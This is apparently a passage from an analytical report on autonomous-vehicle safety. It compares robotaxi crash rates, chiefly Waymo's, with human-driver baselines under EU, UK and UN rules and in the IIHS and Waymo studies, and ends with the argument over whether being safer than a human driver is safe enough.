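Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that had put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars. They removed each driver's braking from the record and let the models respond instead. The simpler model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three cases. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked much earlier than the volunteers, possibly because it overreacts to small sideways movements.

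Leaving out drivers who crashed makes the humans in this comparison look better, but the bias is probably small because only three of the 685 recorded events sampled from were crashes. The study covers only cut-ins where people responded by braking, so it cannot validate or refute the models in other situations. For cut-ins, it shows that the same legal phrase can describe a driver who is slower to respond than an ordinary volunteer or one who is more cautious than almost anybody. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the models need substantial improvement if regulations are to include them.

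### The EU's one in 10 million

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as robotaxis, shuttles and cars that park themselves. It defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. This is a baseline rule with k = 1. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account any available information on accidents, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art.

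A footnote suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is no higher than in comparable transport. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, explains in its guidance that the figure comes from aggregate data on EU road accidents and does not account for how careful drivers perform. It therefore represents roughly average driving, although the main text also requires careful driving. If careful drivers caused a third as many deaths per hour, the matching limit would be one death per 30 million hours.

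Because the figure is set per hour, it is stricter per kilometre for faster vehicles. Under it, a shuttle averaging 25 km/h could cause four deaths per billion kilometres, and a car averaging 100 km/h on a motorway could cause one.

Road testing would need 30 million hours without a death to establish the rate with 95% confidence, equivalent to 10,000 vehicles each driving 3,000 hours in a year. The JRC therefore accepts simulations that weight each scenario by how often it occurs. It also allows a manufacturer to split the target among failures that must coincide to cause harm. If a camera misses one obstacle in 10,000 and a radar misses one in 1,000, both miss the same obstacle once in 10 million if their errors are independent. But heavy rain could impair both sensors and make them miss the same obstacle much more often.

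The EU regulation adds requirements that do not depend on any human's crash rate. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. When another vehicle cuts in, the regulation requires more than a human could do, because its formula for avoidable collisions assumes that the automated vehicle begins emergency braking within 0.1 seconds. The simpler model driver in Regulation 157 needs 1.15 seconds, although that time is measured from an earlier point in the manoeuvre.

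The regulation originally limited how many vehicles of each type a manufacturer could get approved. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 24 March 2026 lifts the limit for automated valet parking.

### Britain's two baselines

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer than they would be without those vehicles. The second aim is close to positive risk balance. A fleet could achieve one aim and miss the other. If robotaxis crashed half as often per mile as the cars they replaced, but were so cheap that people travelled three times as far in them, the number of crashes would rise by 50%.

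The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on human drivers. British courts convict people whose driving fell below what the court would expect of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that test to a single manoeuvre without knowing how often the driver crashes. People in government workshops also described careful driving by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and rarely by statistics.

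The draft principles follow the same approach. They require automated vehicles, among other things, to obey traffic law, anticipate hazards and adapt to the weather. The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. The Department for Transport explains that early trials will be too small to give statistically significant results, that crash rates vary between roads, and that nobody will know a vehicle's crash record when deciding whether to authorise it.

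This is a good argument against making a crash rate the entry test, but it is weaker once thousands of vehicles are in service. The Act then requires the government to report on their performance every year. The government expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to crash as rarely as those drivers do, but only crash data can confirm that. An automated car might anticipate hazards well in every test and still make a kind of mistake that no examiner thought to look for.

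Two of the draft principles restrict the comparison. The first is that vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, so fewer deaths among car occupants could not justify many more among cyclists. The second is that any human data used for comparison should come from similar places and circumstances. The data should also sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so a manufacturer could not rely on beating a national average that includes drunk drivers.

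When an earlier government proposed the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some of them because they wanted a higher one. Industry objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. The consultation on the draft principles ran until 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027.

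### The UN's global rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts for automated driving in general. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that UN Regulation 185 becomes binding in places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries including the United States, Canada and China, and has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules. UN News (2026) reported that Regulation 185 would take effect within about a month, but the Department for Transport gives early 2027, which fits the six months that governments normally have to object to a UN regulation.

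According to Sandhu and colleagues, both texts require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. *Risk Management Core* notes that a phrase like "unreasonable risk" gets its meaning from an acceptance criterion, such as positive risk balance. The global rules leave most of the choice of criterion to the manufacturer and set no single numerical limit.

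UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed explanation of the new rules, calls the competent and careful driver a general concept. A manufacturer may use a reference driver, a description of good behaviour or both, and must explain its choice. The proposal does not presume that any approach is better than another. This flexibility suits vehicles as different as shuttles and motorway lorries, but it also lets two manufacturers meet the same requirement with very different drivers in mind. Much will depend on whether approval authorities challenge manufacturers' choices.

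### Estimating the human crash rate

A manufacturer that compares crash rates needs a human rate for the conditions in which its vehicles drive:

b = human-driven vehicles in crashes ÷ miles driven by those vehicles.

Location usually makes a large difference to the human crash rate. Suppose people have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.9. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a baseline of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. Researchers at Waymo, the American robotaxi company, make this adjustment by dividing the map into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each by the fleet's mileage there.

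The same weighting works for time of day, weather and type of road. Matching by time of day, however, gives a more lenient baseline to a fleet that is busy late on Saturday nights, partly because more people drive drunk then. A careful-driver standard would exclude those drivers. An analyst comparing robotaxis with passenger cars should also remove lorries and motorcycles from both the human crashes and the human miles.

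Many crashes are never reported to the police. Blincoe and colleagues estimated for the US road safety agency in 2023 that about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone go unreported. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the reported crash rate by the share of crashes that are reported. Since about 68% of injury crashes are reported, a reported injury rate of 2.04 becomes 2.04 ÷ 0.68 = 3.0. Fatal crashes need no correction because almost all are reported. A national estimate may not fit a particular city, and Britain's Department for Transport warns that data collection problems in some police forces make local comparisons less reliable.

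Both crash figures also have to cover the same kind of event. A robotaxi's sensors can record a scraped bumper that two human drivers would settle without reporting. If the company counted every such contact while the human figure covered only crashes serious enough for a police report, the robotaxi would look more dangerous than it is. Analysts therefore compare outcomes that are more clearly defined, such as any reported injury or an inflated airbag. The JRC notes that databases record severity in different ways and contain few of the worst crashes, for which a comparison matters most.

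The human crash rate should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet counts a crash whenever one of its own cars is involved. When two human-driven cars collide, police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. If people drive 100 million miles and have 100 two-car collisions, the rate to compare with the fleet's is two crashed vehicles per million miles. Using one crash per million miles would make the human drivers look twice as safe as they were.

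### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its software with a modelled driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), who is sober and never looks away. No real person drives like that all the time, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver's reactions in the same situation.

Engström and colleagues at Waymo based the model's reaction time on surprise. A driver expects, for example, that a car at a side road will wait. If the car creeps forward, evidence against that expectation builds up until the driver responds. Using recordings of real traffic conflicts, the researchers related drivers' response times to how quickly such evidence had built up. The model therefore reacts quickly to a car that shoots out and more slowly to one that drifts out ambiguously. Regulation 157's simpler model uses the same 1.15 seconds for both. A second part of the Waymo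 model determines how hard the driver brakes or swerves.

Waymo's researchers then put NIEON into reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, replacing a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In a study published in 2022, NIEON prevented 62.5% of these crashes and Waymo's software prevented 75%. These results depend on the reconstructions and on Waymo's own model of a human driver. They also cover only conflicts that another road user started, so a car that responds very well but causes conflicts of its own could still do well in the test.

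The Department for Transport mentions that one operator compares its system with an ideal driver, called NIEON, who never gets tired or distracted. The Department thinks this driver may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions. The resemblance is only partial, because NIEON represents attention and reaction, while British law also expects a careful driver to choose a sensible speed before anything goes wrong.

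### How Waymo approves a release

Each new version of the software may drive differently from the last, so Waymo decides separately whether to release each one. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) bases that decision on avoiding unreasonable risk. Waymo considers evidence from its safety methods in a readiness review, and after the release it monitors whether the vehicles meet the measures on which the approval relied.

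A 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo describes the approval criteria in more detail. One is predicted collision risk, which the company estimates for a new version before the public rides with it. Another is collision avoidance in staged and simulated conflicts, measured against NIEON. Others include cybersecurity, traffic rules and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. The approval therefore combines two human baselines with requirements that involve no comparison.

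Because Waymo uses several criteria, it could reject a version solely because it had become worse at yielding to cyclists, even if it crashed less overall. Waymo does not publish the pass marks, so outsiders can see what kinds of evidence it considers, but not how much worse a release would have to be before the company rejected it.

### One fleet, several verdicts

The figures in this example are invented. A robotaxi fleet has 1.6 injury crashes per million miles in the dense centre of a city. In the surrounding region, police reports show 1.2 human-driven vehicles in injury crashes per million miles. On the fleet's streets, the reported figure for human drivers is 2.04, and correcting it for unreported crashes gives 3.0.

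Suppose drunk or distracted drivers account for 10% of the miles on those streets and 40% of the crashes. The remaining drivers have a rate of 3.0 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 2.0. Suppose also that sober, attentive people who habitually speed or tailgate account for another 25% of the miles and 35% of the crashes. Excluding them as well lowers the rate to 3.0 × 0.25 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.15.

| Human comparator | Crashes per million miles | Verdict on the fleet at 1.6 |
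|---|---|---|
| All drivers in the region, reported crashes only | 1.2 | Fails, 33% worse |
| All drivers on the same streets, corrected | 3.0 | Passes, 47% better |
| Sober and attentive drivers on the same streets | 2.0 | Passes, 20% better |
| Competent and careful drivers on the same streets | 1.15 | Fails, 39% worse |

The regional comparison is a mistake because it measures the fleet's city driving against other people's motorway miles and leaves out unreported crashes. The other three are legitimate, and whether the fleet passes depends on which one is chosen. The fleet has a positive risk balance, but it would fail a rule that required it to crash no more often than careful drivers.

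Comparing the fleet with a modelled driver could produce yet another result. Suppose the fleet's software avoids 160 crashes in 200 simulated conflicts started by other road users, and a model of an attentive driver avoids 140. The software passes this test even though it crashes more often than careful people do, perhaps because many of its real crashes begin with its own misjudgements at junctions, which the test doesn't cover.

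The estimate for sober and attentive drivers is also sensitive to the share of crashes caused by drunk or distracted drivers. If that share were 60% instead of 40%, everyone else's rate would be 1.33 and the fleet would fail that comparison too. Police often cannot establish whether a driver was looking at a phone, so two honest analysts could use different shares and reach opposite conclusions.

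## What crash data show about driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to compare their rate of injury crashes with human drivers', but not yet their rate of deaths. Deaths are rarer, and the number of miles needed for a comparison depends mainly on how rare the event is.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet drives N miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability of such a clean record is about e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN reaches 3. With 95% confidence, therefore,

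r < 3 ÷ N.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this rule to American roads. The death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would change the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and raise the distance to about 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 580 million. The rule also assumes that the cars stay the same throughout the test and that one fatal crash does not make another more likely.

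The distance shrinks in proportion as the event becomes more common. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, about 71 times the number of deaths, so proof takes about one seventy-first of the driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance for three different claims:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than people's, after a record with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
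| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than people's, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, the fleet has an 80% chance of passing the test. Bigger differences take far fewer miles to detect. A fleet whose true injury and death rates were 80% below human drivers' would need about 8 million miles to show that it had fewer injuries and about 580 million to show that it had fewer deaths. A company can therefore show that it meets a baseline rule for common crashes long before anyone can check it against a fixed limit on deaths.

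The human death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, with a rise to 1.37 during the pandemic. Because people were driving worse, a fleet compared against the 1.37 rate would need only 219 million miles without a death.

One objection is that the calculation treats the car as a complete unknown on its first day. In a post on a safety engineering mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of several researchers who reworked the problem argues that nobody would develop such a car without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. Safe miles then add to that confidence. But the result depends heavily on the initial level of confidence, so a developer and a sceptic can disagree about the same record.

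### The insurers' study

The most detailed comparison by researchers outside the industry comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Its July preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compares driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024.

The main difficulty was that companies and people report different things. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until June 2025 they had to report any physical contact. A driver in California or Texas has to tell the police only about injuries and damage above $1,000, and many drivers don't report even those. Teoh and colleagues made the two sets of crashes comparable in three steps:

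1. They merged duplicate records, which reduced 1,692 reports from all companies to 977 incidents.
2. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, that took place while a human was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting the car. They also dropped two reports without a usable description, which left 736 crashes.
3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. A crash that set off an airbag always counted. One in which somebody complained of pain but then left the scene generally did not.

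The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles, and people had driven 222 billion miles on the same kinds of road:

- Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 million miles = 1.28 crashes per million miles
- people: 901,525 ÷ 222 billion miles = 4.06 crashes per million miles

Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

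The result depends on the third step, which excluded 308 of the sample's 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure about would give 0.5, or 88% less. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if Teoh and colleagues had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes, which is hard to believe. Across all companies, the reports mentioned police involvement in only 16% of excluded crashes. Adding that share of Waymo's excluded crashes back in would still leave its rate 44% below the human rate.

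The results varied by city:

| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

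Austin had too few crashes to show whether Waymo drives more safely than people. Waymo had two crashes, and people would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than people's. The 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, which is consistent with driving far better or far worse than people.

The weaker result in San Francisco probably has more to do with the baseline. Waymo drove mostly in the dense city, while the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. The official estimate of human mileage there also jumped by more than a quarter in 2024, which lowered the human crash rate. The jump may be due to an error or a change in reporting.

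Waymo's advantage was greatest in crashes that a driver can most easily avoid. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the confidence interval for that figure just includes no difference. Waymo had three crashes involving cyclists, too few for the study to show whether its rate differs from that of human drivers. The estimated rate was 19% higher, with a confidence interval from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high.

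The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, partly because many of the cars were empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 had no occupants who could be injured. Counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes in both groups gives a reduction of 75%. If crashes of empty cars had injured people as often as crashes of occupied ones, the reduction would still have been about 66%, so empty cars don't explain most of the difference.

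Teoh and colleagues report further limits. Many of the companies' descriptions are vague or partly blacked out. They could not divide the data on human mileage by time of day or vehicle type. The comparison leaves out motorways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet operate, and the result may not hold for Waymo in new cities or for other companies. They also warn that crashing less than people does not by itself make a deployment safe. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer than people "on a limited scale" but thinks the federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion.

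### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a comparison covering more than five times as many miles, from the start of its driverless service to June 2026. It compares Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA with human crash data from the same counties. Waymo adjusts the human data for the streets its cars use most and, for injuries, also for crashes that people never report.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction |
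|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

All of these figures include crashes regardless of fault, and count a crash if it injures anyone inside or outside the Waymo car. After 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo's rate of injury crashes there is 84% below that of human drivers, so the city no longer stands out. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco, 87% in Atlanta, 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo's cars have had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the 93 that human drivers would have had. The reduction is 86% for crashes that injure cyclists and 82% for those that injure motorcyclists.

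Waymo and the IIHS researchers find almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%. Waymo's crash rates for both driverless cars and human drivers are about two and a half times as high as those in the IIHS study, because Waymo counts minor injuries and adds unreported human crashes. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo regards the IIHS study as confirming its earlier analysis. The agreement makes it less likely that either result comes from one questionable adjustment. But without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's 82% would fall to 74%, and its 65% for Los Angeles to about 49%.

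The 95% reduction in serious injuries and deaths is less certain because it is based on few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies 3 crashes where 58 were expected. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99%, so the reduction is large even at the lower bound.

With so few serious crashes, how each one is classified can affect the result. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records a death or an "incapacitating" injury, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. In 2025 a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo car in Tempe, near Phoenix. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light in nearby Scottsdale. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to the company's report to NHTSA, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar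 I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's percentages for the Phoenix area imply only one serious crash, so its count seems to omit one of the two. The police may have graded the SUV driver's injury as less severe, or their report may not have arrived. Adding one crash would change the overall reduction from 95% to 93%.

Waymo also announced in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. This claim is weaker than the difference in rates because it assumes that average drivers would otherwise have driven all 271 million miles. The cars drove some of those miles empty, on the way to charging depots or their next passenger, and some trips may have replaced a bus ride or a walk.

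Critics also ask whether robotaxis will increase traffic enough to cancel the benefit. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to grow by more than 80%, which is a miscalculation. Where its cars replace human driving, that figure is too low. With an injury crash rate 82% lower than that of human drivers, Waymo would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes rose. Where its trips replace walking or public transport, no human driving disappears and every mile adds some risk.

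### Deaths

At least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a car travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a 27-year-old man, according to the website Humanoid Liability. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe died after he ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn and another driver then struck him and fled, according to Boing Boing (2025).

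Other drivers seem to have caused both deaths, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count them, just as the human figure includes drivers who were not at fault. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

The IIHS data allow a rough comparison with human drivers. They include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would give about six in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo has had only two over that distance, the 95% upper bound on its expected number is 6.3, slightly above the human figure, so the record falls just short of showing that Waymo's rate is lower. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes up to the end of 2024, but at the human rate there would have been only 1.1 over those 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of none.

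Proving that driverless cars meet a fixed limit is even harder. Showing that they meet the EU's indicative limit would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. Waymo's cars have driven about 18 million hours, assuming an average speed of 15 miles per hour, and their record includes deaths.

### Other studies and who produced them

Waymo's own researchers wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind its public figures. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues reported in 2024 that there were 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed since then, while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. A second paper in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

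The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of insurance claims, which are a useful check because people who want compensation have a reason to file even if nobody called the police. The first, a peer-reviewed paper covering 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the second, which Waymo published and which covered 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower than for human-driven cars in general. Compared with recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of its advantage.

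These studies use different crash records, but they all take the number of driverless miles from Waymo, so an error in that number would bias them all in the same direction. The error would have to be very large to reverse the result. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 20%, its true reduction in injury crashes would be 79% instead of 82%.

### What critics say

The human baseline includes drunk, distracted and tired drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes, distraction to 10% and fatigue to 2.5%. If the same shares applied to injury crashes, with no overlap, and removing those drivers left total miles unchanged, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 1.75 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 62% lower. This rough calculation suggests that these drivers do not account for all of the difference.

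Crash rates don't show whether a car was driving carefully enough before a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, which counts as one injury crash in the statistics. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports the company's statement that the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, faster than a person could have. The car was below the 25-mile-per-hour limit, but parents were dropping off children and a 15-mile-per-hour zone began 40 feet away, so a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

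The roads also differ in ways that adjustment cannot fully remove. Waymo's cities get little or no snow, and the company chooses where its cars go. In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower collisions injure fewer people. Waymo replies that it weights its baseline towards the areas where its cars drive most, which answers the criticism that it compares city streets with rural roads. But the weighting doesn't show how the cars would perform in a snowstorm. Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways, where its cars have started to drive but have covered too few miles to compare.

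The comparison leaves out some harms. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that safety advocates call the data incomplete. Incidents such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance or a junction rarely appear in the data, and neither do traffic violations without a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either.

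An accident in October 2025 shows the effect of that rule. A routing error sent a Waymo car onto a motorway near San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV driver tried to go round it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Understanding AI treats the stop as a serious mistake by Waymo, but nothing touched the robotaxi. Applying the same rule to human drivers and robotaxis is fair only if both are equally likely to cause crashes in which their own vehicle isn't touched, and robotaxis may cause more of these if they stop where people would not.

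Stopping may also cause collisions from behind. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, including 24 in which the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Fault was mixed or unclear in only four of the 78, although this classification relies mainly on Waymo's own reports. Waymo counts 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, so its cars do not seem to have more of these crashes than people do. But this 48% reduction is much smaller than the 96% reduction at junctions, and unexpected braking could be one reason.

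Streetsblog NYC (2026) argues that the cities where Waymo operates have not become safer. Injuries on San Francisco's roads went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. Pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. These totals can't show how safely Waymo drives, because its share of traffic is too small. In 2024 it drove about 0.13% of the non-motorway miles in the San Francisco urban area. Its share was higher within the city and has grown since, but chance alone can move a total of 2,900 injuries by about 2% a year, enough to hide a small effect. The figures do count against the claim that robotaxis have already made a whole city safer.

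### Other operators

No other American company publishes enough mileage to calculate a comparable crash rate, so what can be concluded differs sharply between operators:

| Operator | Public evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271 million driverless miles by city, with crash reports | Fewer crashes and injuries per mile than average drivers on ordinary streets in its main cities. A lower death rate is unproven |
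| Cruise (stopped in 2023) | About 0.75 million driverless miles in one comparison, with crash reports | More crashes per mile than Waymo in San Francisco |
| Tesla robotaxis | Two injury crashes in July 2025, none reported from August to mid-March 2026, descriptions redacted | No usable rate |
| Zoox | Five injury crashes from August 2025 to mid-March 2026 | No usable rate |
| May Mobility | Two injury crashes in the same period | No usable rate |
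| Apollo Go (China) | More than 118 million driverless miles, according to the company, but no official crash data | No usable rate |

Tesla has reported no injury crashes since August 2025, but that can't show its cars are safer than human drivers unless they drove enough miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/N rule, Tesla's cars would have needed to drive about 0.9 million miles without an injury crash to show that they did better. If the two crashes in July count, they would have needed about 1.9 million. Any miles driven with a safety monitor on board would also have to be separated out, because the monitor may have prevented crashes.

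That problem is larger for the figures Tesla has long published on how far its customers drive between crashes while using its driver-assistance software. Customers have to supervise the software and take over when it makes a mistake, so the figures measure the driver and the software together. IIHS adds that supervising brings its own risks, because it is monotonous and many drivers trust the system too much. Even a comparison with matching roads, cars and crash definitions would show little about how the software drives alone.

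How Cruise's driverless cars compare with human drivers depends heavily on which estimate of the human crash rate is used. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared all reported crashes in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise's had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 in its later service. Uber drivers had 15.5, which would make Cruise's crash rate about four times the human rate. But two university institutes had estimated for Cruise that human ride-hail drivers had 36.2 or 50.5 crashes per million miles, and the rate in Cruise's pilot was only 16% above the higher estimate. The highest human figure is more than three times the lowest, largely because it is hard to know how many minor crashes people have.

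Apollo Go's mileage is available, but its crash data are not. According to Steven Shladover, quoted by Understanding AI, Chinese censors remove public posts about automated vehicles crashing or having problems. In April 2026, an outage in Wuhan stopped Apollo Go cars all over the city, some of them on motorways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The outage exposed a weakness in any rate per mile, because a fleet can build up a long safe record and still have a fault that stops hundreds of cars at once. The 3/N rule does not account for such a fault because it treats crashes as independent.

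Waymo's results also don't show that driverless technology in general is safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system in the same automation class as Waymo's, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate.

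## Whether safer than a human is safe enough

Waymo's robotaxis injure people less often per mile than average drivers on the same streets. Some people think that is enough to justify driverless cars, and others want more than a better average. The case for accepting any improvement has three premises:

1. Whatever driving the automated cars don't do, people will do instead.
2. Fewer deaths and injuries are better, whoever would have suffered them.
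3. Every year spent waiting for better cars costs lives that the available ones would have saved.

If all three hold, a company should deploy its cars as soon as their rate of harm r is below the human rate b. A stricter rule, such as k = 0.5, would keep some cars off the road even though they were already safer than the human drivers they would replace.

### The cost of waiting

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, noted that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation tried to answer him in 2017 with a simulation. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes the three policies they compared, which allowed automated cars on the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According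 to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the simulation covered 500 scenarios that differed in when the cars arrived, how quickly they improved and how quickly people adopted them.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions over 15 years, and in all of them over 30. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

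A 10% improvement cannot produce numbers like that by itself. At 35,200 deaths a year, it would save at most 3,520 lives a year, or about 106,000 over 30 years, even if every car in the country were automated from the first day. The larger savings must come from later, better cars, which arrive sooner in the model because the early ones are already on the road and improving. The third premise therefore depends on how much a company learns from public roads that it could not learn from simulation or supervised testing, and on the public tolerating the early crashes.

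The same reasoning could justify releasing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers, provided they improved fast enough. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that this transfers risk from future road users to present ones, for a benefit that may never arrive. The 10% policy avoids this objection because it makes present road users slightly safer from the start.

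Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes has since passed RAND's middle threshold, at least for injuries. The simulation is now more relevant to new robotaxi services, but the first premise is weaker for them. If a new robotaxi is 10% safer than a human driver, but its passengers would otherwise have taken a Waymo, it makes them less safe.
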